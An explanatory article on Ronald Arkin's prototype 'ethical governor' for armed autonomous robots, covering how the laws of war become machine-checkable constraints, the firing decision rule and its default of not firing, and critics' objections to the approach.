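# How prototype ethical governors for lethal robots encode the laws of war

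## What an ethical governor is and which laws it has to apply

An ethical governor is software that stands between a military robot's controller and its weapons. The controller runs the robot from moment to moment. When it proposes an action that involves lethal force, the governor checks the action against stored rules and either allows or suppresses it. The rules come from the laws of war, which are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, and from the rules of engagement, which are a military authority's orders to its own forces about when, where and against whom they may use force. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), built the best-documented prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They reported it in 2009 and demonstrated it on a simulated unmanned aircraft.

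Such a check matters most when a robot can fire without a person's approval. In a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin points out that philosophers take autonomy to imply free will, while roboticists mean only that people have handed a decision to a machine they programmed in advance. Under the definition he adopts, a lethal autonomous weapon can attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. A commander still sets the mission, but nobody is there to refuse at the moment of firing, so the governor restores a point at which the attack can be stopped.

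Arkin's group took the term "governor" from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which a pair of weights spins with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. The robot's governor likewise leaves the controller alone and restricts its output, but according to legal and ethical rules. Watt's weights respond directly to the engine's speed, whereas the robot's governor relies entirely on the robot's own perception to identify, for example, a convoy or a hospital. If the perception software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the governor will apply the rules as if the bus were a troop carrier.

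The designers also define the governor's job formally. If ρ is the response that the controller proposes, and P<sub>l-unethical</sub> is the set of all unethical lethal responses, then no ρ in that set may reach the actuators, the mechanisms that carry out the robot's commands. When the controller proposes such a response, the governor replaces it with the null response, so that the robot does not fire, and notifies the planning software and the human operator. This definition states the goal but not how a program could tell whether a given ρ belongs to the set, which is the hard part.

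### Where the governor sits in the robot

Roboticists distinguish two ways of deciding what a robot does next. A reactive controller links sensor readings directly to actions, so that an obstacle on the left makes the robot turn right. It is fast but does not look ahead. A deliberative planner uses a model of the surroundings to work out a sequence of steps before the robot moves. Planning takes time, and a plan becomes outdated when the surroundings change, so many robots combine both methods in a hybrid architecture. *Incorporating Motivation in a Hybrid Robot Architecture* (Stoytchev and Arkin, 2004) describes a mobile robot, meant to work among people, that combines the two methods with motivational drives. On an armed aircraft, the planner might choose the flight path while the reactive controller responds to a column of trucks that comes into view.

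The governor comes after both, just before the actuators. Its designers thought of it as a bolt-on part that could also serve a purely reactive robot with no planner at all. They did not expect it to carry the whole load. In his final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin recommended three further mechanisms alongside it:

- behaviours that respect the rules from the start, so that the controller proposes fewer unlawful actions;
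- an "ethical adaptor", which uses a computational model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour after an unethical act;
- a responsibility advisor, which tells operators who will answer for the robot's deployment.

### The laws of war and the rules of engagement

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, consist of treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and custom. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace the modern treaties to the first Geneva Convention of 1864 and count 196 states as parties to the 1949 text. This law does not forbid killing in war. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *Out of the loop*, describe it as a body of prohibitions, restrictions and obligations that balances a state's interest in fighting effectively against its interest in limiting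 harm to those involved.

Arkin began with war because such a code exists. In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, he said he had picked a warfare robot over a babysitting robot because "the law is clear". He added that the situations in which a robot must apply the law are often unclear.

Arkin and his colleagues name four principles, which they take from a handbook for US military lawyers. **Military necessity** requires that force bring some military advantage. An army may shell a bridge that carries the enemy's supplies, but it may not shell a village that the enemy has abandoned and that has no further military use merely because it is in range.

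**Humanity**, or the avoidance of unnecessary suffering, rules out inhumane weapons and treatment. A soldier may shoot an enemy rifleman, but not with expanding "dumdum" bullets, and may not use a laser designed to blind him. This principle figures least in the 2009 prototype, whose classes of constraints include one for each of the other three principles but none for humanity. Perhaps the designers assumed that commanders settle most such questions when they decide which weapons to load.

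**Discrimination**, which lawyers also call distinction, means telling lawful targets from protected people and objects. A lawful target can become protected within seconds. An infantryman who drops his rifle and raises his hands is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and shooting him is a crime even though he still wears the uniform that made him a target. A robot therefore needs to do more than recognise uniforms to apply this rule.

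**Proportionality** applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close by. Suppose a supply truck that is a lawful target stops beside a full apartment block. If the bomb that destroys it would probably kill dozens of residents, the law forbids the attack, because the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Arkin and his colleagues instead word the principle as using no more force than the objective needs. The smallest bomb that will destroy the truck meets that standard but may still kill too many people to be lawful.

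Critics also base their objections on these principles. Human Rights Watch's *The Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) argues that fully autonomous robots would be incapable of meeting the law's standards, and singles out distinction, proportionality and military necessity as the rules that matter most for civilians. Much of the dispute is over whether a program can apply a principle such as proportionality, which forbids "excessive" civilian harm but sets no numerical threshold, or whether doing so requires human judgment. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin concedes that programming any ethical code raises widely acknowledged difficulties: the rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the actions they prescribe are vague, and they sometimes conflict with no agreed way to resolve the conflict. He told Fondazione Bassetti that his strategy is to avoid the general problem and start with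 an extremely limited set of situations that existing technology can clearly recognise.

Rules of engagement are narrower than the laws of war and often easier to program. The US military definition that Arkin and colleagues quote describes them as directives from a competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits within which US forces start or continue combat. Commanders draw up the rules with military lawyers. The rules must comply fully with the laws of war, so they can be stricter than the law but not looser. For example, the law may let a pilot attack an enemy convoy wherever he finds it, while the rules for one mission let him attack only inside a marked "kill zone". A computer can test whether a position is inside a zone on a map much more easily than it can test whether a death toll is excessive.

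### Prohibitions, permissions and obligations

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with prohibitions (what one must not do), permissions (what one may do) and obligations (what one must do). Designers can use it to write legal rules in a form that a machine can process.

The law permits a soldier to attack an enemy tank in open country with no civilians near it, because no prohibition protects the tank. The law does not require him to attack, and he commits no war crime if he lets the tank pass. But if his commander has ordered him to destroy every tank in the valley, the order obliges him to attack.

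Many lawful attacks are permitted but not required, and Arkin decided to leave this category out. He told Fondazione Bassetti that he starts by assuming an armed robot may never fire on its own. He then adds every prohibition he can derive from the laws of war, and finally looks for cases in which the rules of engagement oblige the robot to fire. "I'm not looking for permissible constraints", he said. He chose this approach partly because an obligation can be traced to the person who imposed it, which helps establish responsibility. A robot built this way will pass up some shots that a soldier could lawfully take, but this troubles Arkin less than it would an infantry officer, because he attaches no moral weight to the loss of a robot.

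### How the project arose

Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department. He called the work a hard sell, and recalled being surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room when he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting. Arkin lists three graduate students with half-time support and one undergraduate, Duncan, on the project.

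The first year went to an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the general public. Of the respondents, 56 per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The last figure is the most relevant to the governor, which is a mechanism for refusing. The figures do not measure public opinion at large, because the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with considerable computer experience, and only 11 per cent were women.

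Arkin's group spent the second year on design and the third on implementation and testing. They started with the legal and philosophical background, developed a mathematical formalism, designed the architecture, and then built working prototypes of the governor, the responsibility advisor and the guilt mechanism.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin writes that he is convinced robots can comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and so spare civilian lives and property, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly on the battlefield. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and designers can build it without the anger and fear that contribute to atrocities. Because Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, his argument depends on how soldiers behave as well as on the quality of the software.

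It is also a claim about future machines. Arkin calls his group's first steps "very preliminary" and counts better-than-human target discrimination among the problems still to solve. His 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, assumes hypothetically that all the other necessary technologies already exist, according to a synopsis in Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*. The prototype thus addresses only whether software can apply the rules once something else has supplied the facts. It is unclear whether the Army wanted the answer, since Arkin told Communications of the ACM that one hands in such a project and gets little or no feedback.

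### What evidence there is

Most of what outsiders can learn about the governor comes from design documents: a 2007 technical report, three 2008 conference papers, the book, and the 2009 account of the prototype. These show what the designers intended. Arkin's group also ran a few simulations in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The simulations provide evidence that the program behaved as intended in situations its designers had chosen.

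Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system keeps to a stated rule, has been applied to related systems. Arkin's UNODA chapter cites British work on unmanned civil aircraft, in which researchers check that the software selects the most ethical plan available. A proof can cover every case within a model, which a handful of simulations cannot, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out. Neither proofs nor simulations can settle whether a machine that satisfies the encoded rules has thereby complied with the law. Legal and philosophical analysis, including that of Human Rights Watch and of Schmitt and Thurnher, addresses that question.

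The newest work is on test programmes. Arkin and colleagues, funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, are developing a score for autonomous weapons based on many simulated variants of a mission. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean that it exceeds that minimum. Their worked example is a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi, which the 2009 simulations also used. There is no evidence from combat. In 2017 Arkin thought that this kind of software was likely a decade or two away from battlefield use.

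## How a law of war becomes a constraint a program can check

Arkin's group broke the laws of war and the rules of engagement into separate constraints so that a program could recognise an unlawful response. Each constraint is a small database record built around a condition that the program can evaluate as true or false. The group published one example record, a prohibition that protects cultural property such as churches and museums.

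### The fields of the record

| Field | What it holds | Entry in the cultural-property example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active flag | Whether the constraint applies on this mission | Active |
| Short description | A label for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | A ban on attacking cultural property, with examples |
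| Classification | The class used to sort constraints | No entry printed |
| Logical form | The condition the program evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The type determines what follows when the condition is true. If the condition is "the target is an enemy convoy", a prohibition would stop the robot from firing at any such convoy, while an obligation would require it to fire at one unless a prohibition applied. Arkin left permissions out of the design, so the field has no value for them.

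The origin field and the two descriptions are there for people to read, and the governor does not directly use them when it decides. When the governor suppresses a shot, the operator can read which rule blocked it and whether that rule came from a treaty or a commander. The design also passes the descriptions to the responsibility advisor.

The active flag lets the military keep a constraint on file without applying it. A commander might forbid fire across a river on one mission, and his staff could switch the constraint off for the next. The governor does not check inactive constraints, so even a well-written rule protecting hospitals has no effect while its flag is off.

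The designers planned five labels for the classification field: military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention and "other". Double intention is a principle from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. It requires a soldier to avoid aiming at civilians and to try to reduce the harm to them, even at some risk to himself. The labels serve only to order constraints for processing and do not affect what a constraint means. It is unclear how much the prototype used them, since the group says there are six fields but lists seven, and the printed example has no classification entry.

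The content of the law affects the robot's behaviour only through the logical form field. If a qualification appears in the full description but not in the logical form, the operator can read it but the governor will not apply it.

The prototype's formulas use propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as AND, OR and NOT. Arkin told Weng in an interview on the robotics site Robohub that much of his group's work was based on a richer system, first-order predicate logic. He added that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the material is often so explicit. Predicate logic can express rules about individual things, such as "for every building *x*, if *x* is a church and the target is within 200 metres of *x*, do not fire." Propositional logic treats "the target is near a cultural landmark" as one indivisible statement, so the formula cannot distinguish a cathedral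 from a roadside shrine, or an empty museum from one with a machine gun in the window.

### Two memories and a blackboard

Arkin's group keeps the constraints in two databases, called long-term memory and short-term memory. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which seldom change and nobody may edit without special permission. In the design, it also holds standing rules of engagement, which apply across missions. Short-term memory holds the rules for a single mission, such as the borders of a kill zone.

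The design stores only prohibitions in long-term memory, but short-term memory can also hold obligations. Every duty to fire therefore comes from the orders for a particular mission. A robot with the laws of war in memory but no mission orders would never fire, because the governor permits a shot only if at least one obligation is true.

A separate part of the governor, which the designers call evidential reasoning, supplies the facts that the constraints refer to. Its evidence generator takes in sensor data about the target, the controller's proposed action, the geographical limits of the mission and any outside intelligence. It turns these into logical assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone", and posts them on the evidence blackboard. In artificial intelligence, a blackboard is a shared store where one part of a program leaves results for another to use.

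Suppose the aircraft's camera picks up a group of armed men. The perception software classifies them as enemy soldiers and assigns the classification a certainty value. If the value reaches the evidential threshold, the generator can post the assertion TargetDiscriminated. It compares the group's position with the mission map and posts that the target is inside the kill zone. It then compares the position with known landmarks and, if one is close enough, posts TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

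A component called the constraint marshaller now fetches all the active constraints from both memories. A program called the constraint interpreter matches the assertions on the blackboard to the terms in each constraint's logical formula and works out which conditions are true. The governor repeats the whole process with fresh evidence each time the controller proposes an action.

This arrangement keeps the legal formulas short, but only because the evidence generator handles the difficult questions first. The formulas cannot distinguish a target that barely reaches the threshold from one that is almost certain, or a truck parked against a chapel wall from one at the outer limit of "proximity", because the generator produces the same assertion in both cases.

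### From the legal text to the cultural-property formula

The rule on cultural property predates the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require armies that besiege or bombard a place to spare, as far as possible, hospitals, historic monuments, and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The protection lasts only while these buildings serve no military purpose, and the defenders must mark them with visible signs. Arkin's 2007 technical report also includes the exception that misuse exposes cultural property to attack.

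The published constraint keeps the ban and the list of buildings. The designers then had to express the ban in terms that a robot could evaluate before firing, and in doing so they changed its subject. The law forbids an attack on a church, whereas the formula concerns a target near one:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If the aircraft has identified a tank beside a museum, both parts are true and the prohibition blocks the shot. If the tank is in open desert, the second part is false and the prohibition has no effect. If the aircraft cannot identify a vehicle beside the museum, the first part is false, so the cultural-property prohibition does not apply, although the museum is in just as much danger. The robot then holds its fire only because a separate test requires it to identify a target before engaging it.

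The formula is often stricter than the law. The law allows a pilot to destroy the tank beside the museum if he can do so without harming the museum or endangering too many civilians, but the formula forbids the robot from attacking the tank, however accurate the missile. The designers also read "cultural landmark" broadly enough to cover the cemetery in one of their simulations, although the description refers to buildings and monuments.

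Now suppose enemy soldiers occupy the museum and shoot from its windows. Under the Hague Regulations, the building can lose its protection because they are using it for military purposes. The later 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property keeps an exception but limits it to cases of imperative military necessity, while the formula has no exceptions.

A programmer could add an exception in a few seconds by writing AND NOT LandmarkInMilitaryUse at the end of the constraint. The prohibition would then no longer apply whenever the evidence generator posted that someone was using the landmark for military purposes. Deciding when the generator should post this would take longer. Snipers in a bell tower are a clear case, but a radio antenna on the roof or a platoon asleep in the nave is less clear, and no camera can detect whether military necessity is imperative.

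The designers left out the exception, which avoided these judgments and made the robot more cautious. But an enemy who learns of the rule can place his guns beside churches and be safe from the robot, though not from a piloted aircraft. The legal exception exists partly to discourage that tactic, which endangers the churches.

The record contains no distance for "proximity," so either the evidence generator or someone who configures it must supply one. Arkin's group does not give the figure. A sensible distance depends on the weapon. In the group's hypothetical weapon data, a chain gun (a type of automatic cannon) damages structures within half a foot of the point of impact, and a 500-pound bomb damages them within 500 feet. A distance that would keep a church safe from the bomb would also rule out chain-gun fire that lands too far from the church to damage it.

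The prototype bans attacks near a cemetery outright, but near a hospital it calculates how far the damage would extend. In one simulation, a convoy stands close to a hospital. The program can still permit an attack, but it rejects any bomb-release point from which the area of structural damage would cover the hospital. This approach is closer to the law than a flat ban, and the designers do not explain why they did not use it for cemeteries too.

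The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh believes that the values behind the rule of law favour automating its application, but he ends with second thoughts that depend on what laws are. Laws can be conceived as unambiguous rules whose application in a given case nobody can reasonably dispute, or as something less definite, and the prospects for having robots apply them have to be assessed separately for each conception. The border of a kill zone fits the first conception well. "Cultural landmark" fits it only after a designer has listed the landmarks and chosen a distance, and the robot then applies the designer's interpretation of the law.

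### From a long list of laws to a few constraints

Arkin's 2007 report contains a long list of laws, many of them from US Army sources. The Army's 1956 field manual on land warfare, for example, forbids troops from declaring that they will take no prisoners, killing an enemy who has surrendered, pillaging a town or poisoning a well.

The 2009 material on the prototype is far less detailed. It gives the wording of an obligation to engage enemy convoys and of three prohibitions, against engaging enemy units outside the mission boundaries, attacking cultural property and attacking civilian hospitals. It includes a formula only for the cultural-property constraint. The designers say that the prototype uses significantly more constraints than these, but outsiders cannot read the others and so cannot check them.

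Some of the omissions are harmless. An aircraft that can only fly and shoot cannot pillage a town, so it needs no constraint against pillage. The group also dealt with surrender outside the printed constraints, through a step in its decision procedure that reclassifies a surrendered or wounded enemy as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. Other omitted rules bear directly on the decision to fire. The published constraints don't show how the program would handle an ambulance traveling with a military convoy, or captured soldiers sitting in the convoy's trucks.

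The hospital constraint also shows why some laws are hard to write in this format. Its wording comes from the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids attacks on civilian hospitals in any circumstances. Under the next article, however, a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, but only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning has gone unheeded. The printed constraint leaves out this exception. To include it, the designers would have to add a term to the formula and have another part of the system issue the warning, track the time, judge whether the people in the hospital had complied, and post the result on the blackboard.

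Missing exceptions of this kind make the robot hold fire when the law would let it attack. A missing prohibition is more dangerous. If the mission orders require the robot to engage convoys and no constraint covers ambulances, an ambulance in the convoy will not trigger any prohibition. The later calculation of civilian harm might still prevent the attack if the program counts the people in the ambulance as civilians. The default of withholding fire therefore protects people well in situations the mission orders do not mention, but much less well when the orders cover a target and no constraint covers something unusual about it.

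### Whether any list of constraints can be complete

Some critics doubt that designers could ever make the list long enough. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, praises the detail of Arkin's architecture but argues that its decision procedure completely leaves out the hardest step. Before the governor can apply its constraints, the system has to work out which facts matter to the lethal consequences of a shot. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, and Jerry Fodor called it Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking". A reasoner has to find the relevant information without first going through everything else.

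Klincewicz illustrates it with a story by another philosopher, Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. Both are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out to get the battery, the bomb comes too and destroys the battery and the robot. Engineers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working out that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to set irrelevant facts aside, but it uses up its time identifying them.

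Klincewicz argues that an armed robot faces the same choice. Soldiers know when to stop deliberating, but a robot that examines every potentially lethal consequence before it fires will sit idle. One that fires without examining them all will be as rash as the first robot and harm people it failed to consider.

The prototype's designers decided beforehand what would count as relevant, giving it a limited stock of assertions to generate and constraints to evaluate. It doesn't search for further consequences, so it won't get stuck deliberating, but it may permit an attack without considering an important fact. If a convoy stops beside a tank of chlorine and no assertion concerns chemical storage, the governor will evaluate the attack as if the tank were not there. For this design, the frame problem becomes a problem of completeness, because the designers have to foresee, before the mission,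 every kind of fact that could make a shot unlawful.

Klincewicz adds a second objection, the representation problem. Dennett's robots already have symbols for "wagon" and "room" that refer to the right things, but in a real city somebody has to connect the symbols to the world. A militant in civilian clothes looks like a civilian, and a robot has to recognize the disguise before it can determine whether it may shoot. Arkin's group acknowledges that its governor depends on this ability, since it assumes that accurate target discrimination will eventually be possible.

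Klincewicz thinks both problems may be solvable. One possible solution is a program that works by statistical association instead of explicit rules. Another is a hybrid, in which a fast network sorts the information by relevance and passes the result to a system of rules much like the governor. In 2015 he called the association-based programs of the time a promissory note. That assessment is now dated, because neural networks, which work by association, have since made great advances in recognising images and processing language. His main conclusion does not depend on it. He expects any program able to solve these problems to be enormously complex, and therefore to contain more bugs that hackers could exploit. A short list of constraints avoids much of that risk by leaving the frame problem unsolved.

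Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the whole concept, partly because he thinks it confuses laws, rules of just war, terms of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. The record format partly supports this charge, since it puts a treaty, a commander's order and a principle from Walzer's moral philosophy into the same seven fields. Only the origin field records where a rule came from, and the governor does not use that field to decide. The designers could reply that every prohibition is absolute, so the program never has to rank one above another, and that they keep the treaties in a separate memory with stricter controls. That answers the practical worry about prohibitions, but it does not show that a moral principle is still the same principle after someone turns it into a formula.

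Matthias also considers the comparison with Watt's governor dangerously misleading, because it hides a clash of interests. A mill owner wants his engine kept at a safe speed. An army that fields an armed robot wants the robot to obey the law, but it also wants to win, and the same army writes the constraints and sets the active flags. Matthias argues that this clash makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. "Impossible" seems too strong, since armies sometimes adopt rules that require them to give up targets. But the record format does not prevent an army from writing weak constraints.

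He also objects that the concept leaves out conscience and dissent. Unlike a soldier, who can refuse an order for a reason nobody wrote down in advance, the governor can refuse only on the grounds its designers gave it. Matthias went further in an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, whose title quotes his view that using autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

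### Bounded morality

Arkin proposes "bounded morality", under which the robot has to act ethically only in the situations for which its designers built it, and he does not claim that his constraints cover every situation. A machine that guards a fenced strip between two armies, for example, needs no rules about prisoners' labour or occupied towns. He described this strategy of starting small to Fondazione Bassetti. He also told Weng that he wants the architecture to be general, which is compatible with starting small because designers can reuse the same records and memories and write a new set of constraints for each kind of mission.

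Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, agrees in *Robots and respect* that confining them to narrow domains may make it much easier to tell lawful from unlawful targets. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting in such domains is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged, but he still believes something about it is ethically problematic. He rejects the inference that a robot is acceptable as long as it discriminates better than people typically do, because that inference relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist, view of morality.

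How well bounded morality answers the completeness objection depends on which situations the governor is meant to handle, and descriptions of the prototype differ on this. *Robot warriors to get guide to ethics* (2009) quotes a press account that describes the governor as designed for a traditional war, in which civilians have left the area and anyone who points a weapon at US troops counts as a target. Yet one of the group's own simulations places a convoy beside a hospital and a heavily populated apartment building. Constraints that work on a battlefield without civilians could easily be inadequate in that setting.

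The bounds also have to hold during the mission. The prototype can check geographical limits, since one of its published prohibitions forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries. It has no comparable check on whether the situation inside those boundaries is still the kind it was designed for. If refugees walk into the fenced strip, the map will not change, and the governor will keep applying constraints that its designers wrote for a place without civilians. Perception software might recognise the refugees, but only if someone included them among the things it can classify. Otherwise a person has to notice that the situation has changed and withdraw the robot.

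## The decision rule and its default of not firing

Each time the controller proposes to fire, the constraint interpreter works out which prohibitions and obligations are true. The governor then turns those results into one decision using a rule that Arkin's group published as an algorithm of about twenty lines. The rule permits a shot only if the shot passes every test, applied in a fixed order. Otherwise the robot does not fire.

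### The formal aim

The governor has to replace every unethical lethal response with the null response, written ø. This rule requires a definition of "ethical", which Briggs (2010) quotes in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's book. P<sub>lethal</sub> is the set of all lethal responses the robot could make. A subset of these, P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, counts as ethical if every response in it satisfies a given set of constraints in every situation the robot can discern.

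An ethical response is defined as one that satisfies the stored constraints. The program can check whether a response does this. But a robot could meet this definition and still break the law, either because the designers left out a rule or because the robot could not discern something important, such as a hospital that no sensor or map reveals.

Briggs also describes how the controller produces its proposal. Each behaviour is a function that maps a stimulus (p, λ) to a response, where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the certainty value. The function returns ø if λ is below the evidential threshold τ, and otherwise returns the response the behaviour prescribes. The robot runs several behaviours at once, and a coordination function combines their weighted responses into the single response ρ.

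The governor receives only ρ. If one behaviour outputs a missile strike, another outputs continued observation, and the coordination function selects the strike, the governor can block the strike but has no record of the alternative.

### The tests in order

The algorithm is a loop that runs as long as three conditions hold: the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. If a commander withdraws the authorisation, the loop ends, and the algorithm contains no other route to a shot. Within the loop, the governor applies four tests:

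1. The robot must have identified the target with sufficient certainty. If it has not, the algorithm skips the other tests, reports its status and starts again.
2. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the shot.
3. At least one active obligation must be true. If none is, the robot does not engage the target and continues its mission.
4. The robot must have a way to attack that keeps civilian harm within the permitted level, which the program determines by searching over weapons and release points.

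The whole procedure condenses into one logical formula:

Fire = A AND D AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR …) AND H

Here A stands for the three standing conditions, D for sufficient discrimination, each F for a prohibition, each O for an obligation, and H for an acceptable level of civilian harm. The designers call both the prohibitions and the obligations "satisfied" when the shot may proceed, which is confusing because the prohibitions are satisfied when all are false and the obligations when at least one is true.

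The formula does not weigh prohibitions against obligations. If ten orders require the robot to destroy a convoy and one prohibition protects the place where the convoy stands, the robot does not fire. Civilian harm is the only consideration the program measures by degree, and it does so only after the shot has passed the other tests.

The 2009 version of the algorithm has a gap at the fourth test. One line optimises proportionality and the next engages the target, with no instruction for the case in which every available attack would kill too many civilians. A robot programmed literally from these steps would fire in that case, although the designers explain in the accompanying text that the governor suppresses the attack. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) closed the gap by adding an explicit branch in which a robot that cannot achieve proportionality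 does not engage and continues its mission.

### Surrendered and wounded enemies

When a prohibition blocks a shot, the algorithm checks whether the target is someone it identified earlier who has since surrendered or suffered a disabling wound. If so, it reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. If not, it withholds fire, reports the refusal and requests a new plan.

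The program checks for surrender only after some prohibition has come out true, which can leave a surrendering soldier unprotected. Suppose the aircraft's camera records a rifleman in an open field throwing down his weapon and raising his hands. Unless an active prohibition covers people who have surrendered, the algorithm skips the surrender check and moves on to the obligations, where an order to engage enemy soldiers may still be true. None of the published prohibitions covers surrender. The man would be safe if one of the unpublished constraints did, or if the perception software reclassified him before the tests began, and either may be the case.

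The published steps also do not specify whether the man's new status is stored. The governor starts with fresh evidence each time, so unless another part of the system records that he has surrendered, the perception system must recognise the surrender again on the next pass, when he may have lowered his hands or be lying face down.

### What follows a refusal

When a shot fails a test, the constraint interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the actuators. The permitter replaces the outgoing action with one that uses no lethal force. In the prototype, the aircraft resumes its mission.

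The governor also reports which constraints blocked the shot, so that the planner can look for another course of action and the operator knows about the possible violation. In the prose description, the governor informs the planner whether the cause is a true prohibition or the lack of an obligation. The algorithm differs slightly, in that a true prohibition leads to "Report and replan", while the lack of an obligation leads only to "Continue mission" and the general status report at the end of the pass. Informing the planner in both cases seems better, since a commander who forgot to include a type of target in the orders would want to know that the robot isn't firing at it.

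Arkin and colleagues describe the ethical adaptor, a component with a computational model of guilt that can extend a refusal to the rest of the mission. Before a strike, the robot estimates the civilian harm, and afterwards it compares the estimate with reports from its sensors and troops on the ground. If the actual harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, a variable called V<sub>guilt</sub> rises. As it passes successive thresholds, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. If V<sub>guilt</sub> exceeds a maximum value, P<sub>l-ethical</sub> becomes the empty set, so no lethal response counts as ethical until people have reviewed the mission, although the robot can still fly reconnaissance.

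The adaptor partly makes up for the governor's reliance on its own perception, because ground troops may find casualties that the aircraft missed. In one simulated mission, the troops reported two dead noncombatants after the robot had predicted none. But their reports arrive only after the strike, so they can help prevent harm only to people near the next target.

### Four combinations of prohibition and obligation

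The table assumes that the standing conditions hold, the robot has identified the target, and an attack with acceptable civilian harm is available.

| Is a prohibition true? | Is an obligation true? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Orders require attacks on convoys, and a convoy stands beside a church | No fire |
| Yes | No | Soldiers whom no order covers stand in a cemetery | No fire |
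| No | Yes | A convoy that the orders cover drives along an open road in the kill zone | Fire |
| No | No | An enemy truck drives along the same road, but the orders mention only tanks | No fire |

The convoy beside the church would create a contradiction in standard deontic logic, in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so nobody can have a duty to do something forbidden. The prototype avoids this by testing prohibitions first, so the shot is blocked before the obligation is considered. This matches the law, under which a commander's orders cannot authorise an attack that the laws of war forbid.

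The governor departs furthest from ordinary legal reasoning in the case of the lone truck. "Permitted" usually means "not forbidden", and on that reading the truck is a lawful target. Arkin left permissions out of the design, so the absence of a prohibition does not authorize the robot to fire. That authority has to come from an obligation in the mission orders. The printed algorithm is slightly misleading on this point, because a comment beside the prohibition test reads "permission given" even though the robot must pass two further tests before it may fire.

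Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, treats the same case differently. In his scheme, the weapon's software matches its information about a target to one of several switching rules. If the attack is merely "not forbidden", the software gives a human operator the option to carry it out. An operator could then attack the truck that Arkin's robot would let pass. This requires a working link to an operator who has time to look, and if an enemy jams the link, the weapon again does not fire.

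### Why a robot can afford to wait

A rule that prevents some lawful shots can get a soldier killed, because the person he spares may shoot him. Arkin argues that a robot does not need self-preservation as its foremost drive, if at all, and that a commanding officer can sacrifice it without reservation. The robot can therefore keep observing when it is unsure what it is looking at.

One of Arkin's examples shows how this could help, although he uses it to make a different point. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Arkin cites a psychological explanation called scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to their existing beliefs and neglect what contradicts them. The crew believed a hostile aircraft was approaching, and they had their own lives to protect. An uncrewed ship in the same position could have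 waited to identify the aircraft more reliably, risking only the ship.

Arkin's argument is much weaker when human soldiers depend on the robot for protection. Suppose a machine gun in a farmhouse pins down a platoon while an armed robot circles overhead, and the robot's orders oblige it to engage only tanks and convoys. No prohibition forbids firing, but no obligation requires it, so the robot does not fire, and soldiers may die while it waits. A commander can prevent this by adding an obligation to engage anyone who fires on friendly troops. The harm done by the default therefore depends on how well the orders anticipate events, as well as on the robot having no need to protect itself.

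Musandu's scheme handles the farmhouse with a standing "attack-aggressor" rule that has the weapon respond to hostile action by attacking its source or the aggressor's "supporting structures". The rule would save the platoon in this example, but it is far looser than anything in Arkin's published constraints. Supporting structures might include a barn where the gunners slept or the village that fed them.

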